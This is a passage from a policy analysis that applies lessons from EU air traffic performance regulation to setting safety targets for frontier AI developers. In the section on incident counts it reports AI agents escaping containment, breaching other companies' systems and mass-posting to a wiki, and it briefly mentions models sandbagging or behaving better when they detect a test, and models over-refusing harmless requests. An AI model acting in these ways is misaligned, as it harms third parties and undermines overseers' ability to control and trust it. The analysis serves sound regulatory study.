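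It is even harder to show that the grade works as a check on the other targets. For 2022, the Performance Review Body reported good safety results and mixed results for environment, capacity and cost. That is reassuring, but the grade does not measure how close aircraft came to each other. Evidence that the other targets put pressure on safety would most naturally appear in the questionnaire's section on how safety interacts with those three areas, but that section has no target.

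### Safety after 2029

The safety targets will lapse in 2030 because Article 21(3) of the European Union's 2024 regulation leaves safety out of its key performance areas. It instead provides for regular monitoring of "relevant safety indicators", which EASA will help define. Under Articles 58 and 59, the old rules still govern the fourth period and the new ones apply from the fifth.

The safety indicators still act as a control, though a weaker one, because Article 22(2) requires targets in the other areas to take them into account. If separation infringements were rising, for example, the Commission would have grounds to set a less demanding target for costs or delays.

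A regulator of AI developers should be cautious about copying this change. European providers will still need a safety certificate after 2029, and EASA will still have binding rules to enforce. Frontier developers do not need a comparable licence to operate, so a scheme that only monitored their safety would have much less regulation to back it up.

### What a record without catastrophes shows

If a government skipped the grading and set developers the target that matters most, causing no catastrophes, every developer would meet it until one failed disastrously. The years before that failure would reveal very little about the risk.

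Suppose five developers operate for five years without a catastrophe. That makes 25 firm-years, where one firm-year is one developer working for one year. If catastrophes happen at an average rate of λ per firm-year, then:

probability of no catastrophe in n firm-years = e^(−λ × n)

A common way to find the highest plausible rate is to ask which λ would still produce a clean record 5% of the time. This is the upper 95% bound. With n = 25:

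e^(−25λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ 25 = 3.0 ÷ 25 = 0.12

The bound is about 12% per firm-year, or 11% if each firm-year is treated as a single yes-or-no trial. At 12%, the five developers together would average three catastrophes in five years, with a one-in-twenty chance of having none. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of the bound, which is roughly 3 ÷ n if nothing happens in n trials.

It would take a very long time to show that the risk is low.

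| Rate to rule out, per firm-year | Firm-years needed with no catastrophe | Time needed with five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 25 | 5 years |
| 1% | 300 | 60 years |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 600 years |

A clean record is weak evidence of a low rate. Five quiet years are 78% likely if the true rate is 1% and 29% likely if it is 5%, so someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should think the lower one about 2.7 times as likely. That is useful to know, but it is a poor basis for a reward or a penalty.

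Air traffic control can bound its accident rate much more tightly because it handles so many flights. The Performance Review Commission reported that air traffic management contributed to no accidents involving aircraft above 2.25 tonnes between 2020 and 2023. Its figures imply about 10.1 million flights in 2023. By the rule of three, that year alone gives an upper bound of one accident in 3.4 million flights, and including the three earlier years lowers it further.

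The calculation for AI also assumes that the risk stays constant. But developers release new models every few months, and each can do things the last one could not, so five safe years with older models would be a poor guide to the risk from a much more capable model in the sixth.

### Five candidate indicators

A regulator therefore needs something that it can observe more often than catastrophes. Four tests help in judging the candidates:

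- **Validity:** does a better result mean a lower risk of harm?
- **Control:** can the developer change the result through its own efforts?
- **Comparability:** does the same result mean the same thing at two developers?
- **Gaming:** how easily can a developer improve the result without becoming safer?

| Indicator | Validity | Control | Comparability | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident counts | Good for common harms, doubtful for catastrophes | Partial | Poor | Easy |
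| Evaluation results | Good for what a model can do, weaker for what it will do in use | High | Good if the test is the same | Easy once developers know the test |
| Safeguard tests | Good for deliberate misuse, little for accidents | High, but low for open weights | Fair | Harder if outsiders do the testing |
| Time to report | Low by itself | High | Good if the definitions are the same | Moderate |
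| Graded safety management | Indirect | High | Good if one body does the grading | Moderate |

### Incident counts depend on who looks

Incident counts are the AI equivalent of occurrence rates, and evidence from 2026 has shown some of their flaws. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used an AI agent to search public documents for incidents described in enough detail to analyse. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the search found 24. Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, provided 21 of these, and an OpenAI blog post provided the other three. Companies shared two more anonymously.

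Anthropic's incident count is seven times OpenAI's, more likely because Anthropic had published more about its own incidents than because it had more of them. Anthropic's incidents are also spread unevenly across its models, with 13 from one, 7 from another and 1 from a third. The first model may have behaved worse, or Anthropic may have examined it more closely, and we can't tell which from the counts. METR warned that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

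Later events showed that the warning was justified. In July 2026, the press reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped their closed environments and gained unauthorised access to other companies' systems. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that draws on press coverage. Its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) covers several breaches and names Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Modal, a cloud computing company. Counting entries would give one incident, but counting the companies affected would give at least two.

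In September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found an episode that OpenAI had not disclosed. They reported that OpenAI's agents had been writing to DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts and reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

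The activity went back to mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had known about the problem for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face. OpenAI responded that there was no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and promised to publish a framework.

A regulator would have struggled to apply a target for incident counts to this case. The agents' activity on the wiki could count as one incident or as 17,000. The researchers could find it only because the website kept an edit history, which many victims would not have. A target that rewarded fewer incidents would also have given OpenAI one more reason not to disclose the activity.

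Differences in how much developers check can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the invented developer checks half of what its agents do and finds 40 incidents, while a rival with the same amount of agent activity checks a tenth and finds 10. The best estimates of the true totals are 80 for the invented developer and 100 for the rival, so the safer company has recorded four times as many incidents.

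A regulator could correct for this if it knew what share of incidents each developer misses. It could estimate that share by staging harmless incidents without warning and counting how many each developer detects. It would also need a measure of activity to divide by, as aviation divides by flight hours. It could use the number of tasks that agents carry out, although a task might be one email or a week of programming.

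The remaining difficulty is that fewer recorded incidents may not mean a lower risk of disaster. In air traffic control, a separation infringement is one step away from a collision, so fewer infringements plausibly mean fewer collisions. Nobody has established such a link between unwanted posts on a wiki and the disasters that worry AI researchers. The posts may be a useful warning about agents that exceed their instructions, but they don't indicate how likely someone is to use a model to make a biological weapon.

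For these reasons, regulators should collect and publish incident counts without setting a target for them, as the EU does with occurrence rates. The Performance Review Board's public dashboards, which are updated every quarter, are a reasonable model for publication.

### Evaluations and safeguard tests

An evaluation is a test of a model, for example of whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its user. Researchers can give every developer's model the same test under the same conditions, so the results are easier to compare than incident counts. They can also run evaluations before release, when nobody has yet come to harm.

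A score on an ability evaluation makes a strange safety target, however, because many dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help an attacker, but it can also help a company repair its software. If the regulator rewarded low scores, developers would have a reason to make their models worse at valuable work or to have them underperform in the test. Such evaluations are more useful for deciding which precautions a developer must take, with stronger protection required for a model that has a dangerous ability.

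Evaluations of behaviour, such as how often a model deceives its user, are better candidates because a lower score is always welcome. But developers can train their models on the test or on something very similar, and some models can tell a test from real use and behave better in the test. A regulator would have to keep its tests secret and replace them often, which would make it harder to compare one year with the next. European regulators accepted the same drawback when they made their questionnaire harder.

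Safeguard tests measure how well a model is protected against misuse, not how capable it is. Testers try to get the model to help with something forbidden, such as making a weapon, and record how often they succeed or how long it takes. This comes close to measuring the risk of deliberate misuse, and the developer can improve the result by building better safeguards.

The rule of three applies here too. If testers make 300 attempts on the invented developer's model and all fail, the upper 95% bound on their success rate is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. At that rate, if people make 100,000 such attempts in a year, up to 1,000 could succeed. The developer could run many more tests, and 30,000 failed attempts would lower the bound to 0.01%, or up to 10 successes. But the calculation holds only if real attackers resemble the testers, and in practice attackers invent new methods and share whatever works.

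Open-weight models do badly on any safeguard test, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the protection. A regulator that set one safeguard target for all developers would therefore be deciding whether open release is acceptable at all, which is a large political question to settle by choosing an indicator.

### Time to report

The time a developer takes to report an incident is easy to measure and entirely within its control. Some laws already set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and a regulator could set a target for the share of reports that arrive on time.

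The measured reporting delay depends on when counting starts. In the wiki case, about 16 weeks passed between the start of the agents' activity in mid-May and the researchers' report in early September. Counted from when OpenAI learned of the activity, the delay would have been "weeks", according to Reuters. Counting from discovery gives a developer some reason not to look for incidents, since it cannot be late in reporting what it has not found. Counting from the start of the activity removes that reason, but a developer may then do badly because of an event that was very hard to detect. A regulator should record both delays and set its target for the delay after discovery.

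Fast reporting warns others and gives the regulator usable incident data, but it does not by itself make a model safer. OpenAI has complained about the lack of a standard, which suggests that the regulator would first have to define which incidents developers must report, much as the European rules define a runway incursion.

### Grading how developers manage safety

Graded safety management is the part of the European scheme that transfers most easily to AI developers, because it does not require frequent accidents, a common unit of activity or a monopoly. Its five objectives would need few changes, since AI developers also have to find hazards, check their precautions and make sure staff can speak up.

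For example, the invented developer might be asked how it looks for dangers in a new model before release, how it decides whether those dangers are acceptable, and how it watches for problems afterwards. It has written procedures for all three and always follows them, so each answer reaches at least level C. The first two reach D because the company has evidence that its search before release finds real dangers and that managers have delayed a model because of them. The third stays at C because the company has never tested whether its monitoring after release catches anything. The lowest answer sets the overall level, so the company is at C. To reach D, it would have to test its monitoring, perhaps with staged incidents, and show that it works.

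The grade's weak point is that it may not reflect actual safety. Good management should reduce harm, but a company can manage safety well and still release something dangerous that nobody understood. The incident count may even rise as the grade improves, because a developer that improves its monitoring will find more incidents. A regulator that looked at only one measure could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

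Developers could game the questionnaire by writing impressive documents that few people in the company follow. The European experience suggests that they would quickly reach any level that paperwork can satisfy. The leading American developers already test their models before release, so most of them might pass an undemanding questionnaire at once, as 30 of 31 air navigation providers did with the level C target for safety culture in 2015. Only 11 providers met the level D targets for the other objectives that year. The regulator should therefore insist on level D in risk management, which requires evidence of results. It should also revise the questions much more often than once every five years, because the dangers of AI models change faster than those of air traffic.

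The grade could keep its second role as a control, although the pressure on safety would come from a different source. In Europe, the regulator creates some of the pressure through its targets for delay and cost. AI developers have no such targets, but they face pressure from rivals. The questionnaire could ask what happened the last time a safety team wanted to delay a release and the sales team did not, and whether the company has records to prove it. European regulators have never set a target for their own questions about such conflicts, but for frontier AI these are the most important questions to set a target for.

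## Set the targets and agree the plans

Once a regulator has chosen what to measure, it has to decide what value each firm must reach and by when. In Europe, the Commission sets the EU-wide targets and then checks each state's performance plan against them. The work starts 19 months before a reference period begins and can continue until 18 months after it begins if a state and the Commission disagree.

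### The timetable

The European Commission's 2019 charging regulation has a deadline for each step. These are the dates for the fourth period, which began on 1 January 2025.

| Deadline | Fourth period | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 months before the start | 1 June 2023 | National supervisory authorities send the Commission their first cost data and traffic forecasts |
| 15 months before | 1 October 2023 | The Commission publishes a range for each EU-wide target and consults providers, airlines and others |
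| 7 months before | 1 June 2024 | The Commission adopts the EU-wide targets |
| 3 months before | 1 October 2024 | Each state submits its draft performance plan |

The Commission then reviews the drafts. A plan that it keeps rejecting goes through five stages.

| Stage | Time allowed | Latest end, from the start of the period |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission accepts the plan or recommends changes | 5 months | Month 2 |
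| The state revises the plan | 3 months | Month 5 |
| The Commission accepts the new version or opens a detailed examination | 5 months | Month 10 |
| The Commission accepts the targets or orders corrective measures | 5 months | Month 15 |
| The state reports what it has done | 3 months | Month 18 |

Even a plan that passes at the first attempt may be approved two months late, and the process for a fully disputed one would end in mid-2026. It can take longer if a plan lacks a required element, because the Commission has a month to ask for it, the state has three weeks to supply it, and the first five months start only when the plan is complete. The Commission also has no deadline for its final check on whether the corrective measures are sufficient. The plan for the managers of the European network was late too. The Commission adopted it in September 2025, according to *EU adopts Network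 Performance Plan 2025–2029* (2025) by ERA, an association of regional airlines.

Starting early means that the data is old by the time the targets end. The Commission used the costs that states reported in June 2023 to help set targets up to the end of 2029, when those figures will be more than six years old. Data that old is tolerable in air traffic control, where the Commission expected traffic to grow by less than 3% a year.

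During a dispute, the targets in the state's latest draft apply provisionally. Once the plan is final, the state backdates the cost targets by adjusting later unit rates, so airlines recover what they overpaid. The regulation has no such correction for flight delays. Switzerland takes part in the scheme by agreement with the EU, and its provider, Skyguide, says the tariffs in its own plan will stay in force until the Commission decides.

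### The targets for 2025 to 2029

The European Commission adopted the EU-wide targets on 12 June 2024, eleven days late. The targets other than the safety grades are as follows, with the unit cost in 2022 prices.

| Year | Extra distance flown, at most | En-route delay per flight, at most | Unit cost after a fall of 1.2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (baseline) | | | €55.07 |
| 2025 | 2.80% | 0.9 minutes | €54.41 |
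| 2026 | 2.75% | 0.7 minutes | €53.76 |
| 2027 | 2.71% | 0.6 minutes | €53.11 |
| 2028 | 2.68% | 0.5 minutes | €52.47 |
| 2029 | 2.66% | 0.5 minutes | €51.84 |

Flights whose shortest route is 1,000 km should fly an average of no more than 28 km extra in 2025 and 26.6 km extra in 2029.

Total costs can rise by about 8%, from €7.1 billion to €7.6 billion, even as the cost per service unit falls, because the Commission expected traffic to grow by 14% between 2024 and 2029. It wanted providers to spend the extra money on new technology and on controllers, because some of them had cut back training during the pandemic and were now short of staff.

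The Single Sky Committee, which represents the member states, gave a negative opinion on the targets, and the Commission went ahead with them after an appeal committee gave no opinion. CANSO urged the EU to ease the cost targets so that providers could invest in capacity, according to International Airport Review's *All Performance Review Board (PRB) articles*. Six organisations of air traffic staff warned in a joint press release, IFISA's *RP4 Performance Plan Assessment*, that the Commission's assessment of the plans put future resilience at risk.

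### How the Commission tests a national plan

The EU-wide figures are averages, so each state needs its own. For delay and extra distance, the European network plans contain a reference value for every state, and a state that adopts its reference values passes. Romania's reference delay for 2025 was 0.24 minutes per flight and Estonia's was 0.06. Greece proposed 0.69 minutes against a reference of 0.34, explaining that it had fallen behind in recruiting controllers, but the Commission did not accept this.

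Costs have no reference value. The Commission asks three questions:

- Does the unit cost fall by at least 1.2% a year from 2024 to 2029?
- Does it fall by at least 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2029?
- Is the 2024 unit cost no higher than the average for similar providers, which the Commission calls a comparator group?

The invented provider had a unit cost of €98 in 2019 and €100 in 2024, and its comparator group averages €90. It proposes €97 for 2029. Its unit cost would then fall by only 0.6% a year from 2024 and 0.1% a year from 2019, and its 2024 cost is 11% above the group's average, so it fails all three tests.

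The provider would have to reach €94.14 by 2029 to pass the 1.2% test and about €89.50 to pass the 1.0% test. The Commission's percentages count nine annual steps between 2019 and 2029, because it treated the pandemic years 2020 and 2021 as one. With 1 million service units, the stricter 1.0% test would require determined costs of €89.5 million in 2029 instead of €97 million. If the provider had started below its group's average, the Commission would normally have accepted a plan that met only one of the two trends, so €94.14 would have been enough.

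A state can also justify higher costs if they pay only for extra capacity or for restructuring. The Commission applies that exception strictly.

### Which plans passed

In May 2025 the Commission accepted plans from a first group of states, including Italy, Poland and Sweden (Performance Review Board, *EC Decisions*). The same month, it found inconsistent targets in the plans of eleven states (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1040*, 2025). Ten had to lower their cost targets. The eleventh, France, had acceptable costs but shared a plan with neighbours whose costs were not. The Commission dealt with Switzerland separately (European Commission, 2025).

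| Charging zone | 2024 unit cost compared with its group | Yearly change 2024–2029 | Yearly change 2019–2029 | Cost targets in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 0.8% below | −1.3% | −0.9% | Accepted |
| Germany | 29.9% above | −1.2% | −0.2% | Rejected |
| Netherlands | 11.3% above | +0.3% | +2.3% | Rejected |
| Slovakia | 70.0% above | −0.6% | +0.4% | Rejected |
| Latvia | 32.4% below | +10.9% | +9.3% | Rejected |

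Romania narrowly missed the long-term trend, but the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1049* (2025) let it through because it passed the other two tests. Latvia had lost much of its traffic when Russia's war in Ukraine diverted flights. Even after the Commission adjusted for that, Latvia's unit cost would have risen by 1.3% a year over the long term.

States sent in revised plans in August 2025. The Commission accepted some of them on 23 April 2026, nearly 16 months into the period, including Estonia's (European Commission, *Commission Decision (EU) 2026/1034*, 2026). It also accepted Denmark's (European Commission, 2026) and Ireland's (European Commission, *Decyzja Komisji (UE) 2026/1042*, 2026).

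### The Dutch dispute

Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland write a single plan for their part of central Europe. They sent a revised version in August 2025 and completed it in October. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2026/865* (2026), adopted in March and published in April, opened a detailed examination of the Dutch cost targets. The Commission did the same for Switzerland, and for Slovakia in *Commission Decision (EU) 2026/867* (2026).

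The Netherlands had lowered its targets by 1% to 3%, but its unit cost would still rise by 0.3% a year. Over five years, its planned costs exceeded the level needed for the short-term trend by €77 million and the level needed for the long-term trend by €370 million. It offered several justifications:

- **Extra capacity.** It listed €160 million of measures. About half of the money was for training new controllers, mainly to replace those who would retire. This could cover the smaller gap but not the larger one.
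- **The war in Ukraine.** It estimated that diverted flights had cost it 8.4% of its service units. The Commission could not yet tell whether the war or something else had caused the loss.
- **Peaks at Schiphol.** Amsterdam's airport handles flights in waves, so the provider needs enough staff for the busiest hours. The Netherlands put the extra cost at about €40 million a year.

The European Commission reported that the Performance Review Board could not verify the €40 million. It was also unclear whether the figure covered terminal control as well as en-route control.

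The examination could last until late August 2026, and any corrective measures could take until late November, almost 23 months into the period. The Performance Review Board has since published opinions on the revised Dutch, Swiss and Slovak cost targets.

### What the regulator cannot see

The €40 million illustrates a general problem in regulation. The provider knows, or can find out, what it costs to staff the peaks at Schiphol, while the regulator depends on what the provider chooses to explain. Under Article 4 of the 2019 regulation, European authorities can require a provider to hand over its business plan, its investment plans for the next five years and its cost data, and officials may enter its premises where national law allows. These powers did not settle the Schiphol question within the normal review.

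Starting figures matter as much as targets. Greece added €19.5 million to its 2019 costs, which made its unit cost appear to fall by 1.3% a year over the long term. The Performance Review Body found no adequate justification for the change. With the original figure, the unit cost rose by 0.1% a year. An honest error can have a similar effect. Estonia's first plan put its 2024 unit cost at €54.69, 5.2% above its group's average. Its revised plan used actual costs, which lowered the figure to €49.55, 5.6% below the average, and Estonia passed.

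Some states also proposed targets they had already beaten. For most years, Belgium proposed an average delay of 0.94 minutes per flight arriving at its airports, although the 2024 figure was 0.28. Romania proposed 0.32 to 0.40 minutes, although its delay had never exceeded 0.12 in the previous period. The Commission asked both to justify their targets or lower them.

### The ratchet effect

Belgium may have expected worse conditions, but any provider has a reason to ask for an easy target. If it does well, the regulator may expect the same or better next time, so a firm that foresees harder targets will hold back its performance. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because targets move up easily and rarely come down. Martin Weitzman analysed it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980).

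In the European scheme, a new period's cost targets start from the actual costs of the last one. Suppose the invented provider could spend €12 million once on a reorganisation that would save €5 million a year. If it reorganises at the start of a five-year period, it keeps €25 million of savings and ends up €13 million ahead. If it reorganises with two years left, it keeps only €10 million and loses €2 million, because the next period's determined costs will start from its lower spending. It does better to wait until the next period, so airlines get the benefit five years later than they could have.

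The same thing can happen in safety. Luxembourg and the Netherlands proposed safety grades for 2025 to 2028 that the European Commission called "abnormally low", partly because their providers had done better before. The objection was sensible, but it also showed every provider that a good grade will count against it when the next plan is due. It is hard to observe how much providers hold back as a result, since those that do have no reason to admit it.

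### Shleifer's yardstick

Andrei Shleifer proposed a way around these problems in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). The regulator ignores a firm's own costs and looks at what similar firms spend. In the simplest version:

price for firm i = average unit cost of all the other firms

Suppose three providers each handle 1 million service units, at unit costs of €100, €90 and €80. The first may charge the average of the other two unit costs, (90 + 80) ÷ 2 = €85, so it loses €15 million. If it cuts its unit cost to €90, its price stays at €85 and its loss shrinks to €5 million, so it keeps the whole €10 million it saved. Its cut also lowers the prices the other two may charge, which puts pressure on them.

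Shleifer added a fixed payment to each firm, equal to the average the other firms spent on reducing their costs. He showed that if all the firms are identical, the only stable outcome is for each to spend the efficient amount on cutting costs. The regulator does not need to know how cheaply the service could run, and there is no ratchet, because a firm's success never makes its own target harder.

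The result holds only if the firms are alike or the regulator can measure and correct for their differences. The regulator must also be willing to let a high-cost firm lose money, and the firms must not collude.

The European comparator groups are a weak version of this idea, because comparison with the group is only one of the three tests and does not determine the price. The Commission divides providers into six groups by traffic, airspace complexity, cost of living and inflation. France, Germany, Italy and Spain form one group. As in Shleifer's formula, the average a provider has to match excludes its own cost. The Commission therefore compared the Netherlands with an average of €94.01 and Belgium and Luxembourg with €94.13, although all three are in the same group.

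The average of such a small group depends heavily on which countries are in it. In the Dutch group, the unit cost was €124 in Switzerland, €104 in Belgium and Luxembourg and, judging by the averages, only about €54 in Austria. Without Austria, the Dutch cost of €104.60 would have been 8% below the average of the others instead of 11% above it. The Dutch argue that differences in purchasing power and Schiphol's peaks make the comparison unfair, which would mean that Shleifer's first condition does not hold. His second is doubtful too. Skyguide describes its services as vital to Switzerland's safety and sovereignty, and no government is likely to let its only provider go bankrupt.

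### Five years is too long for AI

A regulator that copied the European timetable for AI developers would set targets for products that did not yet exist. METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months.

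At the faster rate, task length grows about twentyfold in 19 months. If a regulator collected its data when agents could handle one-hour tasks, agents would be able to handle tasks of about 20 hours by the first day of the period. European air traffic grows by about 4% over the same time. METR's measure covers software work and does not directly indicate how dangerous a model is, but safeguards designed for an agent that works for an hour are unlikely to suit one that works for days.

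Gan's model of the race gives a similar result. If the regulator collected its first data just as a takeoff began, three racing developers would finish it in 18 months, one month before the targets came into force. Even a slow, coordinated takeoff, which takes 69 months, would end before the five-year period covered by those targets was over. European officials, by contrast, held a Performance Review Board workshop on the fifth period in September 2026, more than three years before it starts.

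Much of the European delay comes from having two levels of government. A single regulator dealing directly with five companies could collect data three months before each year begins, publish its targets a month later and allow one round of objections. The regulator's figure should apply until a dispute over a safety target ends. In Europe the state's own draft applies during disputes, which is acceptable for charges because airlines can get their money back. But adjusting next year's target cannot compensate patients whose operations were cancelled after an attack on their hospital.

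Annual targets, however, make the ratchet effect worse. Suppose the invented developer builds a monitoring system that could cut the time it takes to detect a serious incident from ten days to two. If two days becomes next year's target, the developer gets credit for one year and a permanent obligation. It might prefer to improve to eight days and save the rest for later years. A five-year target would give it longer to benefit, but would be out of date almost at once. The regulator can partly avoid this conflict by not basing a developer's target on that developer's own past results.

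### Comparing five rivals

Shleifer's method avoids that, and comparison is attractive because there are few frontier developers. But he had in mind monopolies in separate markets, while AI developers compete with each other and have many opportunities to talk.

Suppose the regulator gives every developer a safeguard test, scores it out of 100, and requires each to match the average of the other four. If all five get the same score, they all pass, whether that score is 60 or 40. If all five start at 60 and one improves to 70, the target for each of the others rises to 62.5 and they fail, so the developers have a shared interest in nobody improving.

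A payment for each point above the average would be better. If the invented developer can gain ten points for €10 million and earns €2 million a point, it makes a profit of €10 million by improving. The others face the same choice, so all five improve, nobody ends up above the average, and each has spent €10 million without earning a payment. The public benefits, but the developers would save €50 million between them by agreeing not to improve.

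Companies have made such agreements before. In 2021 the EU's competition authorities fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies had agreed not to compete to make their cars cleaner than the law required. Five AI developers with a common safety score would have a similar temptation. They could also settle on a low standard without any agreement, by watching each other, and competition law is much less effective against that.

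Comparing developers could also discourage useful cooperation. An air navigation provider loses nothing by helping its neighbour, and the industry wrote its safety guide together. But an AI developer that published a good method for blocking misuse would raise its rivals' scores and lower its own ranking. At the least, developers should send their results to the regulator and not to each other, which also avoids breaching competition law on exchanging sensitive information.

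A regulator could base the target on the best result instead of the average. Japan's Top Runner programme does this for energy use, basing future appliance standards on the most efficient products on sale. One developer that won't accept a low standard is then enough to raise it, and that developer benefits because its rivals have to catch up. But the best score may come from a model that refuses almost everything, including harmless requests, so the regulator would need a second test of whether models remain useful and would have to count only those that pass.

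### Fixed levels, rankings and triggers

A safety target for AI can be a comparison, a fixed level, or a trigger that applies a requirement only when a model has a certain ability.

| Type of target | Example | Effect of rapid progress | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | Report 95% of serious incidents within three days of discovery | Out of date quickly if it depends on what models can do | Regulator must know what is achievable |
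| Ranking | Score at least as well as the average of the other developers | Moves with the industry | Collusion, or a low standard that everyone meets |
| Capability trigger | Once a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon, its safeguards must pass a strict outside test before release | Takes effect when the ability appears | Developers may hide the ability, or nobody may have foreseen it |

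A trigger suits dangerous abilities best because the regulator does not have to guess when they will arrive. If the invented developer's spring model cannot help a beginner make a pathogen but its autumn model can, the stricter requirement takes effect in the autumn. If no model ever gains the ability, the requirement never applies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use triggers in their safety frameworks, but each chooses its own thresholds and can change them.

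Triggers also reduce the ratchet effect, because the requirement depends on what the model can do and not on how well the developer protected its previous model. But they give developers a reason to understate a model's abilities, which they could do by testing it half-heartedly. Outside testers would therefore need access to the model before release, with enough time and computing power to draw out its full abilities.

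Fixed levels remain reasonable for things that change slowly, such as the time allowed for reporting an incident or the grade for safety management. The regulator could keep those levels for several years, as Europe does, but review the list of triggers every few months.

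## Attach money to the results

In Europe, a provider that keeps delays low may charge airlines slightly more two years later, and one that lets delays grow must charge less. But providers earn no reward for reaching their safety grade early and pay no penalty for missing it. A regulator of AI developers would probably want to pay for safety above all, so it needs to know whether Europe's reasons for leaving safety out also apply to AI.

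### How a delay costs a provider money

Article 11 of the European Commission's 2019 charging regulation requires every performance plan to include financial incentives for capacity, which for en-route control is measured by the average delay per flight. The national supervisory authority consults the airlines and the provider, then sets a pivot value, usually the target in the plan. No reward or penalty applies within a dead band that extends equally far above and below the pivot. Beyond the band, the reward or penalty grows with the distance from the pivot, up to a maximum.

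The maximum reward may not exceed 2% of the provider's determined costs for the year. The maximum penalty must be at least as large as the maximum reward, and the regulation sets no upper limit on it. Under the European Commission's 2024 decision on the targets, the maximum applies at a distance of 0.05 minutes from the pivot if a state's reference value is below 0.2 minutes, and otherwise at 0.04 minutes plus 5% of the reference value.

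Suppose the invented provider has a pivot of 0.20 minutes and a dead band of 0.02 minutes on each side, so no money moves between 0.18 and 0.22. The authority has chosen a maximum of 1% in both directions. The full penalty starts 0.04 + 5% × 0.20 = 0.05 minutes above the pivot, at 0.25. The actual delay turns out to be 0.235 minutes per flight. If the scale is a straight line:

share of the full penalty = (0.235 − 0.22) ÷ (0.25 − 0.22) = 0.5

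penalty = €100 million × 1% × 0.5 = €0.5 million

| Average delay per flight | Effect on the provider's income |
|---|---|
| 0.15 minutes or less | €1 million more |
| 0.165 minutes | €0.5 million more |
| 0.18 to 0.22 minutes | None |
| 0.235 minutes | €0.5 million less |
| 0.25 minutes or more | €1 million less |

The provider pays by lowering its prices. If the delays happened in 2026, its unit rate falls in 2028. With 1 million service units that year, the rate drops by 50 cents, and the charge for the A320 that crosses 500 km of the zone drops by about €3. The money goes back to airlines, though not necessarily to the ones whose flights were late.

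The pivot in this example is realistic. The European Commission accepted a target of 0.20 minutes for Italy in 2026, down from 0.28 in 2025, in *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1058* (2025). Finland's pivot for 2025 was much smaller, at 0.05 minutes, or three seconds per flight, according to *Parameters for the calculation of financial advantages or disadvantages* by Traficom, the Finnish transport agency. The penalty started at 0.055 minutes and reached its maximum at 0.065.

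With a range that narrow, the penalty depends a lot on luck. If all the invented provider's flights are like the A320's, it handles 160,000 a year, so 0.01 minutes per flight is 1,600 minutes in total. A hundred flights each delayed by 16 minutes on one bad afternoon would be enough to move it from no penalty to the full one.

The cap has the opposite effect. Once the invented provider's average delay reaches 0.25 minutes, further delay costs it nothing under this incentive. A provider that can see in August that it will end the year far above that level has no financial reason to reduce delays in the autumn.

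The sums are also small compared with the cost of delays, which EUROCONTROL's *Performance Review Report 2024* put at about €2.8 billion for airspace users that year. If every provider in the EU scheme paid a 2% penalty, the total would be about €140 million, or a twentieth of that cost, although the two figures cover slightly different groups of countries. The European Commission's *Single European Sky annual monitoring highlights persistent capacity shortages* (2024) reports that the Performance Review Body advised states to include strong incentives in their plans for 2025 to 2029.

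Some of the European Commission's rules make the incentive fairer. An authority may count only delays from causes such as staffing, equipment and airspace management, which leaves out weather and strikes. It may also update the pivot each year to account for unexpected changes in traffic. It must choose the method before the period starts and cannot change it later.

Countries that share a plan, as six do in central Europe, also share some of the financial consequences. If delay across the whole block is too high, no provider earns a reward, even if it did well itself, and those that missed their own pivot pay a penalty. If the block as a whole does well, no provider pays a penalty. Each provider therefore has a reason to help a struggling neighbour.

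An easy target becomes more harmful once money depends on it. Italy proposed an airport delay target of 0.35 minutes per flight for every year to 2029, although actual delay had ranged from 0.03 to 0.28 minutes in the previous period. If Italy used its target as the pivot, its provider could earn a reward by repeating its worst recent year, unless the dead band was very wide. The full reward at airports applies when delay is half the pivot or less, which in this case would be 0.175 minutes. The European Commission asked Italy to justify the target or lower it.

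### Why safety carries no reward or penalty

The rules treat the four performance areas differently.

| Performance area | Financial incentive |
|---|---|
| Cost-efficiency | Required, through the rules on traffic and cost risk |
| Capacity | Required, with rewards of up to 2% of determined costs |
| Environment | Optional, with rewards of up to 2% and penalties of up to 4% |
| Safety | None |

The European Commission explained the empty row in one sentence of the regulation's preamble, which rules out incentives for safety because of "its overriding nature". The idea seems to be that safety comes before the other goals and can't be traded against them. If the penalty for missing its safety target were 1% of its costs, a provider might decide that the target was not worth meeting. The Performance Review Body noted that the EU relaxed the targets for other areas during the pandemic but left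 the safety targets unchanged.

This reasoning holds only if something other than money enforces safety, as the certificate does in Europe. For the period from 2030, the European Union's 2024 regulation also requires that rewards and penalties in the other areas leave providers able to meet their obligations under aviation safety law.

The second reason comes from *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), on the reporting of occurrences in civil aviation. It requires staff to report dangerous events and protects those who do. Under the principle of just culture, this protection does not cover gross negligence or deliberate violations. The law also forbids authorities to use the reports to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than aviation safety. Calculating a penalty from the number of reported near misses would at least stretch those limits.

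Just culture protects the controller, so a provider could in principle lose money for every reported near miss and still treat the person who reported it well. But its managers might find ways to let staff know that reports are expensive.

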